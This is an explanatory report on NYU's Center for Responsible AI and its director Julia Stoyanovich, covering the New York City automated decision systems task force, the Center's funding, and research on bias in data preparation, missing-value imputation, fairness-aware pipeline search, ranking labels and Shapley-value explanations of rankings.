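# The NYU Center for Responsible AI: founding, research and public work under Julia Stoyanovich

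## How did the Center begin, what is it for, and who runs and pays for it?

The Center for Responsible AI (R/AI) is a research, education and policy center at New York University (NYU), within the Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn. It began in 2020 and is directed by Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who specializes in data management. Its staff study software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service. They also teach students, officials and the public how such software works, and advise governments on how to oversee it. Most published accounts of the Center come from NYU.

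### What the Center means by its terms

The Center usually calls this kind of software an automated decision system, or ADS. Lawmakers and researchers have not agreed on what counts as one. In *Responsible Data Management* (2022), Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues proposed four criteria. An ADS processes data about people, some of which may be sensitive or proprietary. It helps make decisions that matter for people's lives and livelihoods. It combines human and automated decision-making. Its purpose is to improve efficiency and, where applicable, promote equitable access to opportunity.

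The article's main example is hiring. Employers find candidates, screen them, interview some of those who remain and make offers to a few. Vendors sell software for much of this process, including programs that pick out promising résumés, tools that analyse voice and video from interviews, and games that are supposed to reveal an applicant's personality. An applicant whom the résumé screener wrongly rejects never reaches the interview and may never learn why. Applicants rarely have a say in whether a machine screens them, according to the article, and employers often do not know whether the tool they bought works.

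The definition is broad. An ADS need not use AI, and even a spreadsheet formula can be part of one if somebody relies on it for decisions of this kind. The definition excludes calculators, because they have no particular context of use, and self-driving cars, because the article focuses on systems in which a human has the final responsibility. Some of the article's other examples fit less neatly. Advertising systems may run without anyone watching, but the article counts them as ADSs because platforms and advertisers negotiate the conditions under which they run. Music recommenders count too, although the stakes are clearer for musicians than for listeners. The fourth criterion is the oddest, because it concerns what the designers wanted rather than what the system does. A crude résumé filter built without fairness in mind meets it only because of the words "where applicable".

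The Center has defined "responsible AI" in more than one way. Its *Center for Responsible AI Brochure* describes it as developing and using AI so that it benefits society, with attention to the ethical, legal and moral implications and as little risk of bad consequences as possible. Its home page, *Welcome to the Center for Responsible AI at New York University*, defines it more briefly as making the design, development and use of AI "socially sustainable", which means using technology for good while controlling the risks. In both, the Center also mentions human values, fairness, transparency and accountability, and promises to take "hype and magical thinking" out of the conversation. Few AI developers would object to any of this. The Center's demand that people be able to understand and control decisions that AI helps to make is more distinctive, and the home page adds that people should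 take responsibility for those decisions.

That demand gives the Center a different emphasis from AI alignment, a field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Much alignment research is about future systems more capable than today's. The Center's researchers spend more of their time on the organisation using the system, asking what it is automating and why, where the data came from, and who is responsible for the result. A résumé screener can do exactly what the employer asked and still reject qualified people, and aligning it better with the employer's wishes would not help those applicants. The two fields do overlap. For example, SafeNudge, which João Fonseca, Andrew Bell and Stoyanovich presented in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is a method for safeguarding large language models in real time with an adjustable trade-off between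 safety and performance.

### The city task force

Stoyanovich began this work before she joined NYU. In 2017, when she was at Drexel University in Philadelphia, her project on responsible data management won support from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of US computer science research. The project was part of Data, Responsibly, the research programme she had set up before the Center existed. By spring 2019 she was an assistant professor at NYU, with posts at Tandon and the university's Center for Data Science.

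Local Law 49 of 2018 required New York's mayor to convene a task force on how city agencies use automated decision systems, and Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed Stoyanovich to it in May 2018. Other members included officials from the police, the schools and the child welfare agency, and outside experts such as Solon Barocas, a researcher on fairness in machine learning, and Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. No American city had convened such a task force before. The agencies already had plenty for it to examine. PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019) gives the examples of risk assessments in child welfare and the classification of jail inmates.

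The law required the group to recommend criteria for which systems should come under oversight, a way for people to get an explanation of a decision that affected them, a test for whether a system burdens some groups more than others, and a remedy for people harmed by a system that does. The group also had to advise on what the city should publish about each system and whether the city could feasibly keep an archive of systems and their data. The law did not require the city to follow this advice or to disclose anything that would reveal proprietary information or interfere with law enforcement.

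Within a year, two members complained in public. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) told councillors that members had repeatedly asked for information about the systems in use and that the city had yet to identify a single one. Officials had cited privacy and security. The day before the hearing, they suggested that they might provide two examples, but gave no date. The group had meanwhile developed "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developers and operators would enter specific details about it. The cards drew on academic work, including Stoyanovich's own. The city had the group abandon them at the start of 2019, and the two witnesses could not find out why. They argued that recommendations based on hypothetical systems would be useless in practice, and asked the Council to press the city for examples, to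 give members a legal right to information if the city still refused, and to allow more time if necessary.

In its final report, published that November, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described more than a dozen formal meetings, public sessions in all five boroughs and over 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Its main proposal was a central office in city government to set policy on these systems and help agencies manage them. That office would also have to develop guidelines for deciding which systems need attention first, and a method for determining whether a system has a disproportionate impact. The task force therefore left much of its answer on two of the six matters in the law to a body that did not yet exist. The members were fairly open that this was because they had not reached consensus on everything. In some cases they had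 agreed on a general recommendation because they could not agree on a specific one.

They also failed to settle what an automated decision system is. The law defined it as any computerized implementation of an algorithm that agencies use "to make or assist in making decisions". The Task Force found this definition too broad to work with because it covered a potentially unmanageable number of tools, including some that perform only routine functions. Instead of changing the definition, it proposed that agencies rank their tools by factors such as the use of personal data, how easy the tool is to explain, and the size of the possible effect on a person's liberty or finances.

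The four criteria of 2022 arose from the same difficulty. Stoyanovich and her co-authors refer to the Task Force's "months-long struggle" over the definition, and their answer is similar to the Task Force's. They would keep the definition broad and vary the oversight with the field of use and the level of impact. They also require that a system process data about people and affect decisions that matter to them, which alone would exclude much office software.

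Reactions to the report were cool. StateScoop's *New York City releases algorithm task force report* described its suggestions as broad, and Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) called it "toothless" and objected that most of its pages dealt with background. In December, the AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019) gave a rival account of the whole process, though the institute was itself involved, since Whittaker sat on the Task Force. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the city defended itself against one member's public criticism. The one prompt result was a new post, the Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, which the mayor announced on 19 November in a press release, *Mayor de Blasio Signs Executive Order* (New York City Office of the Mayor, 2019). The officer would write guidelines for agencies and serve as the central resource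 the report had recommended.

NYU's later accounts of this episode are more favourable than those from the time. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, a 2026 profile, credits Stoyanovich with helping to lay the groundwork for responsible AI governance in the city and leaves out her complaints. In December 2020, the Center's directors and affiliates wrote in *Public Engagement Showreel Int 1894*, a document for councillors considering a bill on hiring software, that the Task Force had made important progress but had not gone far towards concrete recommendations. The earlier judgement is more convincing, given what Stoyanovich had told the Council in 2019.

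### Founding and aims

The Center opened in 2020, the year after the report, according to its own brochure. No dated launch announcement has come to light, but the Center was active by 22 September 2020, when it held an online workshop with Queens Public Library. Soon afterwards, Sperrazza covered one of its public webinars for a local news site in *Center for Responsible AI at NYU Tandon tackles big tech questions*.

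The Center probably had two founders, Stoyanovich and Steven Kuyan, and now has one director, Stoyanovich. The notes to an early podcast interview, No Such Thing's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, list each of them as "Co-Founder & Director", and the December 2020 document for councillors names both as directors. Kuyan was director of entrepreneurship at Tandon and managing director of its Future Labs, which support technology start-ups and at that point counted more than 145 companies as graduates. The brochure names only Stoyanovich, under the heading "About the Founder". It is undated, but it mentions a presidential award for early-career scientists that she received in 2025, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Julia Stoyanovich*, so it is several years newer than the sources that name Kuyan. Those earlier sources are more likely to be right about the founding because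 they are closer to it. NYU has not publicly explained the change.

Kuyan's background fits the way the Center first presented itself. The podcast notes call it an "applied research and tool production laboratory" that would speed up responsible AI practices arising from real-world collaborations. NYU Tandon's page for the Center, *Center for Responsible AI*, still has similar wording, partly in the future tense, and says the Center "will become" a place where work already under way around New York can come together. A reader in 2020 could have expected something like an engineering workshop with industrial partners.

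In the brochure, the Center instead has three "pillars". The research pillar covers responsible data engineering, algorithmic fairness, transparency and explainability, and privacy. The education and training pillar is for students, working professionals, government employees and people affected by automated decisions. The policy pillar covers work with government and industry on good practice, which the Center considers more urgent now that federal policy is moving away from regulation. The brochure no longer includes the phrase about producing tools, although the researchers still publish software. The Center already emphasized education in December 2020, when it told councillors that its mission was to educate and engage the public on the design, use and regulation of automated decision systems. Its description of itself seems to have varied with the audience from the start. Its slogan,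 that responsible AI should become the only kind of AI that society accepts, has hardly changed.

Later projects have followed the pillars, including We Are AI (a public course and comic series) and RAI for Ukraine (a research program for Ukrainian students). In September 2025 the Center launched the New York AI Exchange, which brings together researchers, policymakers, employers, labor representatives and community groups.

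### The people

Stoyanovich was still director in 2026, and NYU's pages from that year mention no co-director of the Center. She is also an associate professor of computer science and of data science. *Building a Fairer Future for NYC*, NYU Tandon's account of a 2026 summit on city life, also lists her as co-director of the AI Exchange.

The Center's listed staff, apart from Stoyanovich, has always been small and is hard to trace. Late in 2020 the Center listed four affiliates: Meghan McDermott, Maria Grillo, Mona Sloane and Eric Corbett. Sloane, a social scientist, later became a senior research scientist there. NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich* describes a study Sloane led in that role on what recruiters need to know about the rankings they get from LinkedIn's search tool. NYU Tandon's *Tandon is a vital participant in NYU's new Alliance* reports that Sloane had also organised the launch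 of an earlier university-wide venture. Stoyanovich and the roboticist Ludovic Righetti spoke at the launch and called for a middle way between "techno-bashing" and unrealistic optimism about technology, which is much the same as the Center's position on hype. New York University's *Research Scholar* (2023) is a December 2023 advertisement for someone to develop the Center's teaching materials. NYU's recent accounts of the Center name only its director, so establishing who does what in late 2026 would require a current staff list with roles.

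### The money

Most of the traceable money went to Stoyanovich as a researcher, usually together with colleagues at other universities. The total of these grants is therefore not the Center's funding.

The first large grant is older than the Center. According to the University of Washington's *Responsible Data Science*, the NSF awarded Drexel $1.6 million for "Foundations of Responsible Data Management", which ran from September 2017 to August 2021. Stoyanovich led the project, with partners at the universities of Washington, Michigan and Massachusetts Amherst. It studied the early stages of data work, such as finding, acquiring, querying and ranking data, where the investigators thought that bias and privacy leaks could enter before anyone had trained a model. In 2018 the NSF also began funding two smaller projects that have little to do with the Center's public mission, one on querying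 networks that change over time and the other, with partners in California and Israel, on databases and collective choice.

The second large grant is for FIDES, the Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems. The University of Michigan's *MIDAS leads multi-university collaboration on data equity systems* (September 2021) put it at $2.5 million. Michigan leads the project, with Washington and NYU as partners. The Michigan Institute for Data Science's *Framework for Integrative Data Equity Systems* lists five lead investigators, including Stoyanovich, the only one at NYU. An NSF award under the same name was already supporting a workshop in March 2020. The aim is a framework for a national institute that would let researchers use sensitive data without misusing it. Michigan's example is public transport for disabled people, who travel less on conventional services and so are under-represented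 in the records. Planners would need details such as health and income, which are usually missing from the data and are too sensitive to release where they exist. Even if researchers could share the data, they would struggle to measure whether anyone's life had improved. Neither Michigan page gives NYU's share of the money.

In July 2025, Stoyanovich and Righetti received the most recent federal grant, from the NSF's programme on ethical and responsible research. The Center announced the grant but not its amount.

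The NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025, many of them concerned with diversity and equity. The Drexel grant had ended years earlier, and the award to Stoyanovich and Righetti came after the first cancellations. It is unclear whether the cuts affected FIDES, which has equity in its name and would have been an obvious candidate if any of its money was still unspent.

Besides the NSF, the brochure names three private supporters of Stoyanovich's research: Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's investment and philanthropy company; the Simons Foundation, a New York funder of mathematics and science; and Meta, the owner of Facebook. The list ends with "among others" and includes no amounts, dates or conditions. Meta's support deserves a little more explanation, because Meta runs one of the largest advertising platforms, and such platforms are automated decision systems by the definition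 Stoyanovich and her co-authors adopted. Nothing suggests that the company influenced any finding, but a reader checking this would need to know which projects it paid for.

No budget for the Center itself appears to be public. The best evidence of its finances is a job advertisement from May 2026, New York University's *Administrative Director, Center for Responsible AI* (2026). The post is full-time, lasts three years and depends on a grant, whose source the university does not name. The advertised salary is $90,000 to $130,000 a year, so base pay would total $270,000 to $390,000 over the term. It is not clear whether anyone has taken the job. Six years after it opened, the Center was still looking for a steady income of its own. The director's tasks include recruiting members, supervising staff and finding money for the Center's "long term financial viability and self-sustainability",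 and the brochure invites readers to fund research and teaching, hire the Center as a consultant and book customized training.

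## How does unfairness enter a data system, and what can be done about it?

Much of the research behind those grants belongs to the Data, Responsibly programme. The programme's main thesis is that fairness researchers have concentrated on the "last mile" of data analysis, where a trained model turns a person's record into a score or a yes or no. Stoyanovich and her co-authors think much of the harm happens earlier, when people collect, merge and clean the data, and that repairs at those stages may do more good.

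### How the programme developed

The programme began in March 2016 with *Data, Responsibly*, a tutorial at the database conference EDBT in which Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016) asked database researchers to take up a subject they had mostly left to others. The tutorial covered fairness, transparency and non-discrimination, by which the speakers meant serving people with unusual needs as well as the majority. A search engine tuned to common queries can fail most of its users, because rare queries together outnumber common ones. The speakers already warned that a badly worded questionnaire could bias a dataset, but most of the fairness methods they surveyed dealt with the final stage of data analysis.

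Later that year the same three researchers and Gerhard Weikum organised a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. According to *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016), the seminar brought computer scientists together with social scientists, data journalists and people from government think-tanks, and one of its goals was to find problems that database specialists were well placed to solve.

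The focus on early stages was explicit by June 2017, when *Fides*, by Stoyanovich, Howe and colleagues, proposed a software platform to manage fairness, transparency and data protection at every step from sharing and annotating data to validating the results. (The similarly named FIDES grant came later and is a different project.) The paper's test case was homelessness, where the platform would help recommend a path through city services such as shelters, rehousing and addiction treatment, and measure whether that path worked. The group later released its software as separate tools for particular steps.

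The clearest early argument for the thesis is an arithmetic example in Abiteboul and Stoyanovich (2018), *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*. A database query selects 900 men and 100 women for a classifier to judge, although women are half the population. If the classifier must then fill 100 places with equal numbers of men and women, half of the women will get a place but only one man in 18. If a slightly looser query had returned 1,000 men and 500 women, the same rule would give places to one woman in ten and one man in 20. There is still an imbalance, but the classifier has much less to correct. The example assumes that the looser query still returns suitable people, which somebody would have to check.

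Stoyanovich and colleagues developed the argument into a research agenda in two articles, both called *Responsible Data Management*. The first appeared in 2020, and the second, a shorter article from 2022, also defined automated decision systems. Database researchers have taken up the idea. In *The Cambridge Report on Database Research*, Ailamaki, Madden and colleagues (2025) describe responsible data management as part of their field's mainstream agenda. However, Stoyanovich is one of the report's many authors, and the keynotes, tutorials and papers it cites as evidence show academic interest, not use by employers or agencies.

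### Where bias comes from

Both articles take their categories from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 divided bias in computer systems into three kinds. Pre-existing bias comes from society and shows up in the data. Technical bias comes from how the system works. For example, a ranked list must place one of two equally good candidates above the other, and readers pay far more attention to the top. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use. If hiring managers trust a tool that keeps favouring one kind of applicant, they hire more applicants of that kind, and the tool then uses those hires as evidence of what a good employee looks like.

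The categories overlap in practice. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success. The 2020 article cites this as an example of emergent bias, but the pattern presumably came from records of who had done well before, which would make it pre-existing bias too.

The authors compare data to a mirror to explain why pre-existing bias is hard to deal with. A reflection can look wrong because the mirror is warped, as when data is poorly measured, or because the mirror accurately reflects an unjust world. Someone who sees only the reflection cannot tell which.

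Their example is the SAT, the admissions test that many American universities use. The average and the shape of the distribution of maths scores differ between racial groups. One reader may believe that the test measures academic potential well and see no bias in the data. Another may believe that scores mostly reflect who could afford preparation courses, in which case the data are distorted. A third may think that the test accurately measures what students have learned, but that unequal schooling gave some of them less chance to learn it. No calculation on the scores alone can settle which reader is right.

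The choice of remedy depends on whether the test scores are distorted. An employer who trusts the scores would use them unchanged. One who thinks they are distorted might take the top scorers within each racial group, or ignore the test. The simplest correction, which the authors call a blunt instrument, is to require that the people selected have the same demographic makeup as the applicants. An employer might then have to interview more women, but would have no guidance on which women to choose.

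Outside evidence can partly test beliefs of this sort, because it can show that a measurement is distorted, even if it cannot show how the world ought to be. Stoyanovich and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such beliefs cannot be tested and can only be stated openly, which is a little too strong given another of their own examples. In Oakland, California, two largely non-white, low-income areas had 200 times more drug arrests than other areas, while estimates based on a national survey put drug use at about the same level across the city. Police also patrolled poor neighbourhoods more.

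Some of the methods in the two articles require the user to write such beliefs down. In one example, a moving company hires people partly on their ability to lift weights. The user draws a diagram of what influences what and marks each path as acceptable or not. The user allows gender to affect the hiring score through lifting ability but not directly, and does not allow race to affect it by either path. An algorithm then estimates what each applicant's score would have been if they had all belonged to the same group, and ranks the applicants by those estimates. The ranking can be wrong if the diagram is wrong, but critics can see the diagram and dispute it.

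### How routine data work changes the numbers

Technical bias is easier to handle because engineers can measure what their own software does. Much of the two articles covers ordinary steps that few people would consider decisions about fairness.

Imputation, the filling in of missing values, can introduce unfairness. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the form lets them leave gender blank. Fifty men and 200 women do so, which leaves 450 recorded men, 300 recorded women and 250 gaps. A common method fills every gap with the most frequent value, here "male". The cleaned data then contain 700 men and 300 women.

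This can also distort any later check for discrimination. Suppose the employer interviews 30% of the men and 10% of the women, whether or not they gave their gender. The 700 people recorded as men include 200 women, 20 of whom got interviews, so the apparent rate for men is 170 out of 700, or about 24%. The rate for women is still 10%. The measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to about 14, although the employer's treatment of men and women hasn't changed.

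A more accurate method could still choose only from the values on the form. If a non-binary applicant left the gender question blank because neither answer fit, the method would record them as a man or a woman. Some fields should stay blank because there is no value to recover, such as the home address of a homeless applicant.

Filtering and joining can have similar effects even when they don't use gender or race. Keeping only people in ZIP code 10065, one of the richest parts of Manhattan, may change the racial make-up of a dataset. Joining a list of patients to their clinical records may remove a larger share of young patients, who are less likely to have such records. Some programs use a ready-made table to convert names into numerical vectors. If the table lacks rare non-Western names and the program drops records without a vector, it removes people from particular ethnic groups.

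Even a group represented in correct proportion may have too few records for a model to handle it well. If African Americans make up 13% of the population but 2% of the training data, the shortfall is obvious. Native Americans might make up 0.2% of the data and be in correct proportion, but that is only 20 people in a dataset of 10,000, and a model may treat them as outliers. In 2019, Abolfazl Asudeh and colleagues developed a method to find such gaps. It checks combinations of characteristics, such as race with sex and age group, against a minimum number of records. An expert picks the combinations that matter, and the method then identifies which extra data to acquire, taking the cost into account. In their experiments, adding data made the classifier more accurate for minority groups. The method's weakness is that it uses the same minimum for every prediction task, although some tasks need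 many more examples than others.

A data scientist may run dozens of these steps in a row, and a shift at any of them is easy to miss. The 2022 article describes Ann, a fictional data scientist at a job-search company, whose model keeps matching older people with jobs that pay less than they would expect. This happens because older applicants often left "years of experience" blank for fear of age discrimination, and Ann filled the blanks with the most common value, which was too low. The model then underestimated the salaries they would want.

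Stefan Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Sebastian Schelter built a software library called mlinspect to catch errors like this. It maps the operations in a program written with the usual Python tools as a graph, then runs the program and records how each operation changes properties of the data, such as the share of each demographic group. In the job applicant example, it could show that women made up 40% of those who gave their gender but only 30% of all applicants after imputation. It could not show whether a change was wrong. A filter that alters the age profile, for example, may be there for a good reason.

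### Testing the thesis on imputation

These examples show that imputation can cause unfairness, but not how often it does. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Still More Shades of Null*. They compared 15 techniques for handling missing values, using six types of model and seven datasets from areas such as lending, hiring and health care. They ran 29,736 pipelines, each going from incomplete data to a trained and tested model.

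The researchers started with complete datasets and deleted values, so they could compare each result with a model trained on the full data. The deletions followed three patterns that the statistician Donald Rubin defined in the 1970s. Let X be the data and R a record of which values are missing. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a clerk loses some forms, so P(R | X) = P(R). They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on recorded data, as when women withhold their salaries more often than men, so P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs). They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing value itself, as when low-paid people hide their pay. The researchers also mixed the three patterns and tried changing the pattern between training and testing.

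They judged the models on accuracy, fairness and stability. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Their main fairness measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the model correctly identifies. To measure stability, they trained 50 versions of each model on random samples of the training data and counted how often the versions agreed about a person. A decision that flips when the sample changes slightly is close to arbitrary for the person concerned, however accurate the model is on average.

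No technique for handling missing values performed best in every case. Three of the more complex ones generally gave the best accuracy, including miss-forest, which uses decision trees to predict missing values. But filling gaps with the median or most common value sometimes worked about as well. Deleting incomplete records was usually a poor choice, and on a small diabetes dataset it lowered the F1 score by as much as 0.1.

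The fairness results do not fit the thesis well. For every imputation technique but one, a model trained on imputed data was about as fair as the same type of model trained on complete data. The exception, boostclean, cleans the data and trains the model together. On an income dataset it cut the true positive gap from about 0.1 to nearly zero, but its F1 score was 0.08 lower than that of other methods. On two other datasets it made fairness slightly worse. Imputing missing values equally well for each group did not reliably produce a fair model either.

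This is evidence against the idea that choosing a better imputer will usually make a system fairer. It does not refute the example of the 500 men and 500 women. When the researchers made gaps depend on characteristics such as sex and age, they left those characteristics complete, so the software was not guessing anyone's gender. They also created the gaps artificially, because they knew of no real datasets with documented gaps of the kinds they wanted to compare.

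Other researchers would judge the techniques by how closely the completed data match the original distribution. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) compares 73 algorithms on 24 datasets in this way, and criticises the emphasis on methods like miss-forest that fill each gap with a single value. Arif Khan and colleagues found that their own measure of distribution was a poor guide to a model's accuracy. The two positions are compatible, because a city counting how many women applied for housing needs the right distribution, while a bank may care only about its model's predictions.

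### Choosing between goals

If no technique is best at everything, somebody has to decide what matters most. *VirnyFlow* (Herasymuk, Protsiv and Stoyanovich, 2025) presents a system in which the user starts by listing goals and giving each a weight. These goals can include accuracy, stability and equal selection rates for groups defined by both race and sex. The system then searches for good combinations of imputation method, fairness correction, model and settings.

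It cannot try them all, so it gives each type of pipeline a score:

s = Σ wᵢμᵢ + (θ/c) Σ wᵢδᵢ

Here wᵢ is the user's weight for goal i, μᵢ is the average result so far, δᵢ is how much the results vary, c is the running time, and θ sets how much risk to accept. A pipeline gets more attempts if it has done well, or if it runs quickly and its results vary enough that it might still do well. The system abandons weak pipelines after training them on part of the data.

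In one test, the researchers gave VirnyFlow and two established systems an hour each to build a model that predicts whether low-income people have public health insurance. VirnyFlow reduced the difference in selection rates by race from about 0.18 to 0.07. Its F1 score was about 0.60, against 0.63 for both of the other systems. Whether the lower score is acceptable in exchange for the smaller difference depends on what the prediction is for, and the researchers leave that choice to the user.

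The comparison favours VirnyFlow, since the researchers set it to optimise for fairness and its rivals to optimise only for the F1 score. They left out existing systems that do optimise for fairness, saying these lacked public code, necessary measures or other features. On the other two datasets, VirnyFlow's lead was mostly small compared with the variation between runs. The published tests also concentrate on choosing and tuning models, which is again the last mile. VirnyFlow can search over imputation methods and fairness corrections, but the tests provide little evidence of how much that helps.

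### Can better data work make a bad system respectable?

Some critics dismiss all such technical repairs as "fairwashing", meaning that they cover up discrimination and even make it look legitimate. For example, a company that sells software for judging applicants' personalities from video interviews could balance its training data, check every step with mlinspect and report equal selection rates for men and women. These repairs would make the software easier to sell even if its scores had nothing to do with the job.

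Stoyanovich and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2020. But they regard dismissing every technical attempt as fairwashing as the "techno-bashing" that Stoyanovich and Righetti also rejected. They think a technical fix is only part of a remedy, that there is "no guarantee" it helps at all, and that a person must always be responsible for the decision. They also think some products can't be fixed. They describe tools that predict job performance from body language as at best "an elaborate random number generator", and say employers should have to show that whatever a tool measures is relevant to the work.

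This is a good answer to the charge that the researchers are naive, but a weaker one on what vendors will do with the research. The tools described here can count groups and compare error rates, but none tests whether a video score is related to the job. The authors also write that there is "no ambiguity" about attempting a technical fix when a system introduces bias of its own. There surely is some ambiguity with the video software, because it may be better to stop using it.

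Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader criticism in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, an interview with Justin Hendrix (2026) about Green's book *Algorithmic Realism*. He argues that data scientists should judge an algorithm by its effects in the world, and that measures of accuracy and fairness are a poor substitute. As a new graduate, he helped build a model to tell the city of Memphis which run-down properties needed investment. The team struggled to get data on the houses, and its website stopped working soon after the handover because the city had too few technical staff to maintain it. Above all, Memphis lacked the money to repair or demolish the buildings the model picked out. In later research, Green found other tools that scored well on paper but whose users misunderstood the output or did not want it.

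Stoyanovich and her co-authors would accept much of this. They define a system as data, algorithms and the context of use, and they insist in the 2022 article that designers remain responsible after a system goes into use. They call harms that appear only then emergent bias. But they admit that such bias is especially hard to detect, and they deliberately leave remedies that go beyond technology out of the article. The 2017 homelessness project could have met the same obstacle as the one in Memphis, since a well-chosen sequence of city services doesn't help someone if no housing is available at the end.

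Green's criticism also applies to the programme's recent experiments, because the imputation study and the VirnyFlow tests both measured predictions on stored records. To answer him, researchers would have to follow an employer or agency that changed how it prepared its data, and find out whether different people got jobs or services as a result.

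## How can people see why a system scored or ranked them as it did?

Some applicants will lose out however carefully an employer prepares its data, and they will want to know why. Publishing the code would show that everyone went through the same procedure, but Stoyanovich and colleagues argued in their 2020 article that this does not address the main problem. The same program can work less well for people whose group is rare in the data or whose records have more gaps, and nobody can see that by reading the code.

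Knowing the formula behind a ranking may not help people understand it, even if the formula is only one line long. In the talk *Revealing Algorithmic Rankers*, Stoyanovich, Miklau and Goodman (2016) said that a known scoring formula makes a ranking transparent "only syntactically, not actually". A score is absolute, but a rank depends on how others scored, so an applicant who learns that she scored 10 still doesn't know whether 10 is good.

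Different people also need different explanations. A rejected applicant needs to know what counted against her, whether the information was correct and what she could change. An employer, who is responsible for the decision, needs to know whether the tool relies on things that matter for the job. An auditor needs to look for patterns across many applicants, which no single applicant can see. Jenny Yang, a former commissioner of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, has proposed a federal standard that would define an adequate explanation separately for workers, employers and technologists. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to give candidates a little of this information, namely which characteristics a tool assesses.

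### A label for rankings

In August 2016, Stoyanovich and Goodman (2016) proposed a "nutritional label" for rankings in a blog post. Food producers have to list what is in their products, so shoppers don't have to test the food themselves. The proposal would likewise make whoever produces a ranking responsible for supplying information about it. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presented Ranking Facts, a web tool that generates such a label from a table of data and a scoring formula. The paper's main example is a ranking of American computer science departments.

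The label starts with the recipe, which lists the features in the formula and their weights. The ingredients, listed next to it, are the features most strongly associated with a high rank in this dataset. The two lists can differ. For example, the recipe for ranking departments included their students' average score on the GRE, a test for graduate applicants. But the top ten departments' scores had much the same range and median as those of all departments, so the GRE did little to decide the order, whatever its weight.

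A feature with a low weight can also matter a great deal. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) give the example of eight college applicants whose score is 40% school grades, 40% SAT result and 20% essay. Ranking them on the essay alone gives the same top four, in the same order, as the full score. The fourth place depends on how the college breaks ties, which slightly weakens the example. With the same tie-breaking, the SAT alone would also pick these four, though in a different order. The example still shows that weights are a poor guide to what decides the outcome.

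The stability part of the label deals with how easily the order could change. Suppose an employer scores three applicants on a test and an interview:

| Applicant | Test | Interview | Score, weights 50/50 | Score, weights 55/45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | 90 | 70 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| Ben | 80 | 81 | 80.5 | 80.45 |
| Cleo | 70 | 92 | 81.0 | 79.9 |

With equal weights, Cleo comes first and Ada last. Moving five percentage points of weight from the interview to the test reverses the order, and few employers could explain why the test should count for 50 percent rather than 55. Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta point out in *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* (2022) that small changes like this can have profound consequences.

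Ranking Facts measures stability by fitting a line to the scores in rank order. In the published example, it treats the ranking as unstable if the slope is 0.25 or less, because neighbours' scores are then very close. This test is crude because it depends on the scale of the scores. The scores in the table fall by half a point per place, so the ranking would pass as stable, but dividing every score by ten would make it fail without changing the order. Yang and her co-authors mention alternatives, such as testing each feature separately or modelling the uncertainty in the data. *MithraRanking* (Guan, Asudeh and colleagues, 2019), by some of the same researchers, describes a later tool that helps users find weights that give a more stable or fairer ranking, within a range they consider acceptable.

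A single stability figure for a whole ranking can also hide how much stability varies between items. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, measure stability for each item instead. In their made-up ranking of universities, the leader would fall to third with four fewer papers on computer systems, but to fourth only with 17 fewer. The top three are close together and well ahead of the rest, which is more useful for a student to know than their exact order. In CSRankings, the real ranking used in much of this work, they found most of the top ten fairly stable.

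The last two parts of the label are fairness and diversity. The fairness part uses three statistical tests to check whether a group is as common near the top as its share of the data would suggest. It then labels the result fair or unfair, which oversimplifies somewhat, since a test on a short list can easily miss a real difference. The 2018 version could handle only features with two values. The diversity part shows the make-up of the top ten beside that of the whole list. In the departments example, every department in the top ten was large.

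### Explaining one person's place

Ranking Facts describes a ranking as a whole, but an applicant wants to know about her own position. ShaRP, short for Shapley Values for Rankings and Preferences, is software for this purpose, and its developers published it in the 2025 proceedings of VLDB, a leading database conference. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among the players. In ShaRP the players are a candidate's features, and the winnings are the places she gains. If N is the set of all n features and v(S) is the gain from a set of features S, the Shapley value of feature i is:

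φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The formula gives the average amount that feature i contributes when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a candidate's test result alone would lift her 2 places, her experience alone 1 place, and the two together 5. The test adds 2 places if it comes first and 4 if it comes second (5 − 1), so its value is the average, 3. Experience adds 1 or 3 (5 − 2), so its value is 2. The values add up to the full 5 places, with the 2 extra places from the combination divided equally between the two features.

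A ranking program usually cannot run with a feature missing, so ShaRP replaces the values it leaves out with those of other candidates, ranks the altered candidate again and averages the results. The widely used method SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, does something similar for a model's score. ShaRP can explain a candidate's score, rank or place in the top ten, or why one candidate ranked above another.

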